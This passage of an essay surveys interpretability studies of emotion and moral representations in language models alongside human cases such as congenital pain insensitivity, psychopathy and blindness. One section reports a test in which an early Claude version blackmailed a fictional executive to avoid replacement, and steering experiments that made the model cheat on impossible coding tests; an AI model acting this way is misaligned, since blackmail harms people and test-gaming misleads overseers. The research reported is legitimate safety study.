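Here $A$ is the set of texts with the concept, $B$ is the set without it, and $h_i$ is the list of activations for text $i$ at one layer. Researchers call $v$ the difference in means, and they usually rescale it to a length of 1.

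Suppose a tiny model has two activations per text. Two stories about suffering give (5, 1) and (3, 3), which average (4, 2). Two stories not about suffering give (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0), which rescales to the direction (1, 0), so only the first activation matters. To probe a new text, a researcher measures how far its activations lie along this direction. A text with activations (4, 7) scores 4, which suggests it is about suffering, and one with (1, 7) scores 1, which doesn't. Another kind of probe is a simple classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples.

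To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model is running:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

With $\alpha=3$, the activations (1, 7) become (4, 7), the same as those of the text about suffering. The later layers then process the text as if it had produced those activations.

A probe can be accurate without showing that the concept affects anything. A patient's tobacco-stained fingers are good evidence of a raised risk of lung cancer, but scrubbing them won't lower the risk. Similarly, a probe for suffering might detect hospitals, which often appear in stories about suffering, or information that the model never uses. Steering is an intervention, like getting the patient to stop smoking. If adding the direction to the model's activations changes its choices, and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't, then the direction can help cause those choices.

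Steering can also mislead. Strong steering may produce activations that no real text would, and the model's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Adding a direction also shows only that it can affect the output. To find out whether the model normally depends on it, researchers remove the direction, or the parts of the model that produce it, and see what changes.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

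In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "guilty", the model wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each emotion's average.

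The stories for every emotion covered the same number of topics in the same proportions, so most of the topic information in the activations should cancel out. The team also removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral texts and called the results emotion vectors.

The vectors activated in situations that people would associate with an emotion, even when the text didn't name it. A message from someone whose dog had died that morning activated the "sad" vector, and one from someone with a burglar at the door activated the "afraid" vector.

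A stricter test keeps the topic and almost all the words fixed and changes only how bad the situation is. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The team compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with a dangerous dose of 8,000. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. A program that counted pleasant and unpleasant words would rate both prompts as equally positive because of the user's good mood, so the result shows that the vector represents more than the emotional tone of the words. The model may well have been trained on many warnings about overdoses, though, so this isn't strong evidence about unfamiliar cases.

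The later layers also reflected negation. In the early layers, the emotion vector was similarly active at the emotion word whether the text said "feeling" or "not feeling", but by the late layers it was nearly inactive for the negated version. Methods that average single words cannot make this distinction.

### Valence and arousal among the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which the 171 vectors differ. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly separated calm emotions from intense ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first dimension correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

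This did not surprise the team, who expected that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show a similar structure. They treated the result as a check that the vectors made sense. The arrangement is therefore further evidence that the model has learned associations, which much simpler systems can also learn.

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, but other models have a similar organisation. Kozlowski and Boutyline found it for evaluation, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports it for valence and, less clearly, for arousal. These results concern how models represent emotion words and emotional texts, and don't replicate the effects on Claude's behaviour.

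### Steering preferences and behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's preferences by asking it to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, which were devised for ranking chess players. The more often the model chose an activity, the higher its rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

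The model tended to choose activities whose descriptions activated vectors for pleasant emotions. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector. These correlations don't show whether the vectors affected the choices.

The team then steered the model while it processed half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the more strongly a vector had correlated with the ratings, the larger its effect tended to be when added (a correlation of 0.85).

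The steering result is much better evidence than a correlation with human ratings, because a representation of valence that had no function in the model would not change its choices. However, steering may partly change how the model represents the activity itself. If steering with "hostile" makes formatting a table seem like formatting a table for someone unpleasant, the model would avoid it for a different reason.

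The vectors also affected the model's behavior. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. (The released version rarely does so.) Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

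Strengthening an emotion vector did not always produce more of the same behaviour. A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but a large increase led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. These effects resemble what the emotions do to people, and would be hard to explain if each vector only made certain words more likely.

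A further experiment makes that explanation even less plausible. The team gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat on the tests more often, but in some cases its reasoning remained calm and methodical, with no emotional language.

### Functional emotions and felt emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

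Their method gives a good reason for this caution. They expect it would also extract vectors for hunger and physical soreness, which the model could learn from text like any other concept. A vector for soreness would help the model predict what a character says after a long run, and adding it would presumably affect the model's output, but nobody would infer from this that the model had sore muscles. Similarly, finding a vector for suffering would not show that the model suffers.

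The vectors also don't persist as moods do. They mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next one. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and when the story ends they may return to emotions suited to Claude's own role. The team tried to train a probe to detect a character's emotion continuously, even when that emotion wasn't relevant. The probe did well on their test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The model may still track a character's emotions by looking back at earlier tokens when needed.

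According to Anthropic, the model acquired the emotion vectors in pre-training, and later training changed how they activate. Later training increased the activity of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", for example, and reduced that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This suggests that the model learned the emotion concepts from pre-training data, much of it text, and not from human feedback. Text is less clearly the source of the model's behaviour, since the steering experiments used a model that developers had already trained to act as a helpful assistant. When a user asked for help optimizing engagement among young, lower-income users who showed "high-spending behavior", the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning. That could reflect what people write about exploitation, Anthropic's training against harmful requests, or both.

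### Moral foundations in 14 models

Base models, which have had only pre-training, give cleaner evidence about what can be learned from text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

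Yu and colleagues began with vignettes that psychologists had written for each of the five moral foundations. Each vignette describes someone's conduct in one sentence. They used a language model to expand the set to just over 200 vignettes per foundation, and human experts reviewed the additions. They also included vignettes about breaches of social convention. For each foundation, they computed a difference in means between its vignettes and either the others or those about convention.

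Comparing immoral acts with merely unconventional ones is a useful control because both kinds of vignette describe someone breaking a norm. The team also checked that the moral vignettes did not simply contain more negative words. An automatic sentiment score from −1 to 1 averaged 0.21 for vignettes about loyalty, 0.01 for those about convention and −0.19 for those about authority. But this score depends mostly on individual words, and a writer can describe a disgusting or treacherous act in neutral language. The check therefore doesn't rule out a difference in how unpleasant people find the acts themselves.

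The team then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They gave each model only the text of a post and measured how far the model's activations lay along each direction. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on average than non-moral posts at the best layer. The models had therefore acquired some information about all five foundations before being trained to follow instructions.

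The separation was better than chance but modest. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority had about a 61% chance of scoring above a non-moral one, and a post about loyalty had about a 56% chance, where guessing would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer for each foundation from among those where the direction pointed the right way, which somewhat inflates the figures. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers on average. But Reddit posts are very different from one-sentence vignettes, so any transfer from one to the other has some significance.

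Instruction training had no consistent effect on how easy the foundations were to separate. It made care easier to separate in the smaller Llama model and sanctity easier in Mistral, but made all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model. In both Llama models, it reduced the share of layers where the direction pointed the wrong way, from 33% to 4% in the smaller one and from 25% to 3% in the larger. The result fits the team's view that instruction training rearranges moral structure that pre-training has already created.

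### Steering the foundations

Yu and colleagues steered the models during a moral questionnaire answered on a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing harder along a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation roughly in proportion, and pushing the other way lowered it. Some effects were small. A push one-fifth as large as the typical activation would raise the score by about 0.3 points for the instruction-trained version of the smaller Llama model and by less than 0.1 for the base version.

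The team also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a model's activations as sums of a few features from a very large set. In the smaller Llama model, some features for care distinguished descriptions of physical suffering from those of emotional distress, so the model has more specific information about suffering than a single direction for care would suggest. In most cases tested, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction changed the answers at least as much as steering with the direction itself.

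Steering a model along the directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity also tended to make it describe itself as more conservative, which matches surveys of people. The directions therefore affect more than answers to one questionnaire. But people who write about purity may more often express conservative opinions, and the sanctity direction may make the model's answers resemble theirs. That association would be enough to produce the effect, so the result doesn't show that the model represents anything more.

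### How sanctity fares

Sanctity, the foundation nearest to "sacred", was among the easier foundations to distinguish. The largest separation of any foundation in any base model was for sanctity in the smallest Qwen model. Sanctity was also unusually far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the instruction-trained version of the smaller Llama model, the score distributions for sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, compared with only 0.07 for loyalty and authority.

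This is encouraging for the idea that text contains distinctive information about sanctity. However, the foundation covers much more than the sacred. The definition that Yu and colleagues used for labelling features includes purity, disgust, contamination and depravity. A direction that separates disgusting acts from unfair ones could do well on these tests without helping to distinguish a relic from a clean plate. (Two of the few features that the team linked to sanctity in a base model concerned Christian education for children, which is closer to the sacred but very narrow.)

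The positions of the other foundations also don't match the usual version of Moral Foundations Theory. The theory groups care and fairness as individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations, which hold groups together. In most of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was separate from the other binding foundations. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14 models, which weakens the team's claim that the models represent five distinct foundations.

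### Six probes and the role of corpus statistics

A smaller study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), used three base models from the OLMo family. It added liberty to the five foundations and trained a separate linear probe for each of the six, using 32 pairs of sentences per foundation. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

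The probes were almost perfectly accurate, although each test used only 16 sentences. Their accuracy over the course of one model's training is more informative. It averaged 51% before training, no better than guessing, then rose to 73% after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000. The model's architecture didn't change and it received no human feedback, so the improvement must have come from predicting text. This is unusually direct evidence that a learner can acquire information about moral content from text alone.

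The six moral probe directions were distinct but partly aligned. The average cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment. The shared part could be specifically moral, or it could be emotional intensity, since moral sentences are more emotionally charged than neutral ones. Settling this would take several probes for different kinds of non-moral emotion, to see whether they align as much, but the study included only a single sentiment probe.

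Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that the directions fall into individualizing and binding groups. In the smallest model, the theory's division never ranked higher than fourth out of the ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. But the test was too weak to provide much evidence either way. With only ten possible divisions, the theory's division had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck, and researchers usually require a chance of no more than one in twenty.

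Care and sanctity formed the most consistent grouping, appearing together at 10 of the smallest model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both involve protection, of people from harm and of sacred things from degradation. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that sanctity stands apart. But the pairing was fairly loose, and at one middle layer sanctity was closer to authority (cosine 0.30) than to care (0.23). The two studies also used different models and contrasts, so neither arrangement necessarily holds for language models in general.

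Reblitz-Richardson attributes the structure to corpus statistics, meaning which moral words and subjects occur together. That is almost certainly true in some sense for a model trained only to predict text, but it doesn't show that the model lacks moral concepts. People who learn "chivalry" from novels also rely on patterns in text. The attribution is more useful as a warning against drawing conclusions about human psychology from the model. Two moral foundations may be close together in a model because writers mention them together, even if the human capacities behind them are separate.

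Probes also can't show whether a model uses what they detect, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The study includes preliminary steering experiments but doesn't compare the moral directions with random ones.

### Moral content, norms and the word "morally"

A part of a language model that affects the model's moral answers may not be specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". This prompt concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A part that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

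To separate moral judgments from other kinds of evaluation, Liga and colleagues used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as one in which a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. A last set described things that were simply good or bad, such as a harvest. Five people who did not know the intended categories confirmed that the pairs fit them. The researchers then showed each pair to 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, both with and without the word "morally".

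They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words. For each pair of phrases, they scored the model's answer by adding the probabilities of words like "good" and "justified" and subtracting those of words like "bad" and "wrong". They then ran the worse phrase again with one head's output copied from the better phrase. If the score for mocking the child rose from −0.6 to −0.5, for example, that head's effect would be 0.1. Earlier tests on other moral prompts had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed especially important for moral answers.

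These heads were no more important for moral judgments than for judgments of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect was the same for moral and other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral norms (a ratio of 0.90).

The researchers also removed the ten heads' contribution and measured how much of the model's preference for the better phrase disappeared. The table gives the typical percentage loss. The first two prompts began with example sentences that used "good" and "bad". They measured preference differently in the other rows, so it is more useful to compare the columns than the rows.

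| End or form of the prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| "is morally", after examples | 23 | 28 |
| "is", after examples | 18 | 21 |
| "is", with nothing else | 24 | 22 |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30 | 35 |
| "is socially" | 37 | 35 |
| A choice between two labelled options | 24 | 21 |

Removing ten random heads had a much smaller effect, for example about 3% when the prompt ended in just "is". Removing the selected heads also eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts in sentences from the ETHICS benchmark, which Liga and colleagues had not written. The result in the last row of the table is less certain, because the heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models, and removing them increased the preference in two models.

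The heads seem to belong to a general system for evaluating what people do and what happens to them. Without "morally" in the prompt, they accounted for the same share of the effect for winning or losing a raffle as for a breach of manners, even though a raffle result involves no conduct to judge.

The features that had seemed moral, however, responded mostly to the word "morally" itself. They were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as for a real moral case, and nearly inactive for moral cases without the word. A researcher who had tested only prompts ending in "morally" would have mistaken these features for representations of a moral concept. Liga and colleagues found them with sparse autoencoders that captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may well represent moral content in ways that these features miss.

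The models could tell the norms apart. When asked to categorize a phrase, they matched the category confirmed by human raters on 81 to 92% of prompts. This information had a small effect on their judgments. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% and weakened other preferences less or not at all.

Steering confirmed that the norms have much in common. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from the non-moral norms, such as prudence and manners, and added it while the models processed other pairs. Adding this direction made moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments more favourable in all 14 models. This is the closest result in open models to the effect of the "blissful" vector on Claude's preferences, and it occurred in both base and instruction-trained models.

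A shared system for evaluation isn't a defect. Psychologists disagree about whether people make moral judgments with a separate capacity or a general one. A shared system also suits thick concepts, because "cruel" and "rude" could use the same representation of badness along with different information about what kind of badness it is. But it limits what earlier results show. If steering a model along a direction changes its moral verdicts, that is evidence that the direction affects evaluation, but only tests with other norms can show whether it is specific to morality.

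### Using an evaluation and appreciating a reason

When researchers added a "desperate" vector to a model, it cheated more often, which would not be expected if the model only recorded how people rate words. The steering experiments therefore show that the representations help determine what the model does, rather than only recording which words go together. Some of them also respond correctly to differences, such as the size of a dose, that ordinary word counts would miss.

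A program can use an evaluation without appreciating anything. A navigation program assigns each road a number that rises with traffic. If a programmer raises the number for one road, the program chooses another, and the same number affects its estimate of the arrival time. Yet traffic jams don't matter to the program. This shows that an evaluation's influence on behaviour isn't enough to establish appreciation. It doesn't prove that language models lack appreciation, and their representations are far richer than the navigation program's.

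There is also an alternative explanation specific to language models. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about a character, usually the assistant. An author can write a convincing desperate man without being desperate herself, but she needs to know what desperation makes people do, and she will write different scenes if she decides that he is calm. A model could use its emotion concepts in the same way, and steering would then change which character it portrays.

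A more direct test of appreciation would involve someone else's suffering. Suppose a model can help a stranger in pain, but doing so would make it perform worse at its assigned task. Researchers could weaken its representation of the stranger's pain without changing its representations of what other people would approve of and what its developers reward. If the model then helped less often, the pain itself would be affecting its choice, not just the expected disapproval. None of these studies separated these two influences.

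Even a positive result would not settle the philosophical dispute over what it takes to grasp a moral concept. Some philosophers think it requires being motivated by the concept, and a model whose choices depended on a stranger's pain might meet that requirement. Others think that appreciating the badness of pain requires having felt pain, and changing a model's activations could not show that the model had felt any.

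## People who learn the words without the experience

A few people have never felt pain but talk about it much as everyone else does. They have congenital insensitivity to pain, a condition in which the nerve cells that detect injury either fail to develop or don't work. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) estimates that about one person in a million has it.

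These patients have to learn what "it hurts" means from other people. This makes them one of the closest human cases to a learner who gets the word "pain" from text alone, although they have also watched others wince, limp and cry.

### What people without pain know about it

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how such patients judge other people's pain. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog article about the study, describes the tasks. None of the twelve patients showed discomfort when researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C to their skin. The patients and a large control group read about situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. They also judged pain from facial expressions. Finally, they watched clips of accidents, such as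 a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, and rated the person's pain. The clips contained no grimaces or cries.

The patients rated the described situations much as the control group did, and they inferred pain from faces about as readily. But they rated the filmed accidents lower, disagreed more among themselves and reacted with less distress.

The difference between the tasks fits the distinction between association and application. Anyone can learn from conversation that having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic is agony. But nobody has told the patients how much this gymnast's fall would hurt, so they have to work it out from the height and the landing, while people who have been hurt in falls can also draw on that experience.

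The format could also explain the result, because the clips were both unfamiliar and on film, while the questionnaire was neither. A better comparison would present the same accidents both as clips and as written descriptions. The patients were also not necessarily wrong about the clips, since the study compared their ratings with those of other viewers, not with reports from the people who fell. And with only 12 patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference on the questionnaire.

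The patients also completed an empathy questionnaire, which measured how strongly they tend to share other people's feelings. As a group they scored about the same as the controls. But patients with higher empathy scores saw much more pain in both the faces and the accidents, while the controls' scores had no such relation to their ratings. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people can recognise and empathise with pain without a normal experience of it. They add that such people may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathetic enough to compensate.

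Danziger thinks this limitation is fairly common. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* reports that he thinks everyone is more or less insensitive to another person's pain when they can't see an injury or a pained expression, as with many chronic pain patients.

### Brain responses to other people's pain

According to one popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it in their own pain circuits. Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this in *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009). They scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls as they looked at body parts in painful situations or faces in pain, with instructions to imagine how the person felt. Because the condition is so rare and Danziger led both studies, some patients may have taken part in both.

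The researchers expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that are active when people feel pain. *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) quotes this prediction and reports that both regions instead responded normally in the patients.

Activity in these two regions can't show that a patient who looks at an injured hand is sharing the pain. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reports that the brain's "pain matrix", a set of regions that includes both, also responds normally when researchers apply painful stimuli to patients who feel no pain from them. The activity may instead reflect how intense or attention-grabbing a stimulus is. Danziger's team suggested that it reflects the unpleasant emotional significance of what the patients saw.

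However, Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that more activity in these regions was associated with more physical arousal in the controls but not in the patients. The more empathetic patients had more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that people use to take another person's perspective, a relation not found in the controls. The patients seem to have reached similar judgments partly by using imagination where other people could draw on memories of being hurt.

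### Pain words and emotional distress

Patients can also use pain words about themselves, so using the words correctly is weak evidence that they have felt pain. According to a case report reproduced in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Headache* (2005), patients may adopt other people's pain language to avoid seeming strange.

Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a 37-year-old woman who took a temperature test several years before she first complained of pain. The test included measuring the temperatures at which cold and heat became painful, and her threshold for painful cold was recorded as 14.5 °C on her right foot and 9.7 °C on her left. Presumably she was estimating what other people would call painful.

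She later fractured her pelvis, probably during labour, and a large bruise pressed on a nerve. Four months after the birth she reported buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis. She began to say that her hip "hurt" and that she "suffers" if she walks too far. Her doctors could not simply take these words at face value, because she had no earlier pain to compare the sensations with. They concluded that she was in pain partly because she sought treatment, as people do for sensations they want to stop. (Whether a first pain also teaches someone something new about its badness is a separate philosophical question.)

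The main problem with using these patients as examples of text-only learners is that they do feel emotional pain. Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, interviewed five adults with one genetic form of the condition. All five felt a normal range of emotions, including painful ones, and the researchers say the same of people with the two more common forms. Four of the five belonged to one extended family, but other clinical reports contain similar findings. The woman in the 2005 case report had burned herself on a radiator and given birth twice without feeling any pain. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car crash, she developed the only physical pain she could remember, a headache so severe that she couldn't concentrate at work.

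These patients feel little or no bodily pain, but they know grief, fear and humiliation. Jarrett suggests that they may draw on these feelings to empathise with people who are injured. If so, they learn "pain" much as readers learned "plarous" from an alien's diary, by attaching familiar feelings to an unfamiliar word. Their success is therefore good evidence that someone can understand a great deal about bodily pain without having felt it, but not that someone who has never suffered could understand suffering.

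### Psychopathy and moral judgment

Psychopathy looks like a better test because the missing experience is emotional. Its traits include callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsiveness. Researchers usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, a set of 20 items that a trained assessor scores using an interview and official records. A common claim is that psychopathic people know moral words without feeling their force, so they use "cruel" as a label for what other people dislike.

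James Blair tested part of this claim in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). He used the distinction between moral and conventional transgressions, which most children make at a young age. They say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair presented short stories about both kinds of transgression to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men in British secure hospitals. He asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if an authority permitted it.

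Unlike the non-psychopathic men, the psychopathic men did not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting someone as a mere breach of the rules. They were also less likely than the non-psychopathic men to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

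These answers are hard to interpret. The men may not have known the difference between a moral rule and a convention, or they may have known it and condemned everything to seem reformed, as Blair suggested. A man who hopes for release has a reason to tell a psychologist that all rules matter.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts by whether they were moral violations. They told the prisoners in advance how many of the acts were violations, which removed the incentive to condemn everything to make a good impression. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

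The later study is stronger evidence about what psychopathic people know, because it was larger and dealt with the main problem in Blair's. But it made the task more like a test with correct answers. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly by judging which ones most people regard as moral violations, just as GPT-3.5 could rate words by estimating how people feel about them. Sorting them correctly would show that he can apply the distinction, but not whether he sees anything wrong with hurting someone.

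Blair's finding has not held up well as a general claim about psychopathy. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of many studies and found a real but small relation between psychopathy and moral judgment, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The study did not measure whether the offenders cared. The claim that they don't rests mostly on how psychopathic people behave, and callous behaviour is part of how assessors identify them.

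### Psychopathy and emotional words

Experiments on emotional words come closer to testing whether words affect the people who know them. In *Abnormal Processing of Affective Words by Psychopaths* (1991), Williamson, Harpur and Hare showed prisoners strings of letters and asked them to decide quickly whether each was a real word. People usually recognise emotional words faster than neutral ones, as the non-psychopathic prisoners did. The psychopathic prisoners were no faster with emotional words, and the electrical activity in their brains differed less between the two kinds of word.

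In *They Know the Words, but Not the Music* (2006), Karina Blair and colleagues used a priming task like Hauser and Schwarz's to test whether psychopathic people have a general problem with language. Psychopathic people sped up less than other people did when both words were pleasant, but just as much when the two words were related in meaning, so the weakness seems specific to emotion.

Lorenz and Newman (2002) describe the pattern as a paradox. Psychopathic people appraise emotional material normally when asked about it, but make less use of it when it could guide their judgments and behaviour. If that is right, a study that only collected ratings of words would miss the deficit. But the evidence for this deficit comes mostly from small groups of male prisoners, and recognising a word a few milliseconds faster is very different from caring about what it names.

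Psychopathic people also get angry, bored and frustrated, and they want things. They may even have a capacity for empathy that they don't usually use. Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands touching each other in affectionate, painful or neutral ways. The offenders' brains responded less than those of 26 controls, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. A person who can empathise on request can draw on emotions that a text-only learner would not have.

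### Colour and appearance for people born blind

People who have been blind from birth have no experience of colour and can't get it through touch, so almost everything they know about colour must come from language and from reasoning about what they have heard. Colour is not an evaluative concept, but blindness is still a useful comparison because the missing experience is easier to specify than in psychopathy and more completely absent than in many cases of insensitivity to pain.

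Blind people learn many of the relations between colours. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, asked people blind from early in life to judge how similar colours are. Their answers roughly reproduced the colour circle, in which orange lies between red and yellow. Language also conveys some of colour's less literal associations. Barilari and colleagues (2018) found that blind people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

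For *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to sort or order animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about everything except colour, even though colour was the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words. The blind participants seem to have inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but she can't infer in the same way that an elephant is grey.

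In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested people's understanding of colour as well as their knowledge of facts about it. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and gave similar explanations. Blind adults had therefore learned the explanations from language better than the individual facts. Both groups also made similar inferences about invented objects that nobody had described to them before. Applying the concept to these new cases is fairly demanding, since it requires knowing what colour is for.

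Blind and sighted people still use their knowledge of colour differently. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of Congenital Blindness on the Semantic Representation of Some Everyday Concepts*, asked people to judge which everyday things are most alike. Sighted people used colour when they compared fruits and vegetables, but blind people did not, even if they knew the colours. For a sighted person, redness is part of what comes to mind with the word "strawberry", while for a blind person it may be a fact she can recall when it is relevant.

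### What the three groups have in common

People in all three groups answer direct questions well. Patients who have never felt pain know how bad a dentist's drill is, psychopathic prisoners can pick out the moral violations on a list, and blind adults can explain why stop signs are all the same colour. The differences appear mainly when the task doesn't point to the missing quality. Patients underrate a fall when nobody cries out, emotional words speed up psychopathic people's responses less than other people's, and blind people leave colour out when they compare fruit. Similarly, the language models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested rated words for emotion fairly well but seldom mentioned feelings unless asked.

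This resemblance may have quite different causes in the two groups. A blind person has no reason to think about colour when choosing fruit, but a psychopathic person has good reason to notice that someone is afraid. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a task that asked directly about animals' colours, on which blind participants disagreed with sighted people. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust tests that name the quality they are testing for, because a learner could pass them and still fail to notice suffering that nobody had labelled.

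None of these groups shows what language could do for a learner with no affect at all. Pain-insensitive patients can still draw on grief and fear. Psychopathic people have weaker responses to some emotional cues, but they can still be hurt, pleased or frustrated. Blind people have the full range of emotions, so their grasp of colour shows how far language can replace a missing sense but is little evidence of whether it could replace caring. People in all these groups also learned to speak among others who comforted them, scolded them and reacted to what they said.

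Probably no human being could learn evaluative words without ever having cared about anything. An infant who was indifferent to food, warmth and faces would have little reason to listen to anyone, and might never learn the words.

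## What theories of moral meaning require of a learner

Language models, unlike infants, have learned to write fluently about cruelty and justice without any sign that they first had to care about something. Whether a model means anything by "cruel" depends on what gives the word its meaning. Philosophers disagree about that, so two philosophers could accept every result about ratings, probes and steering and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

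### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

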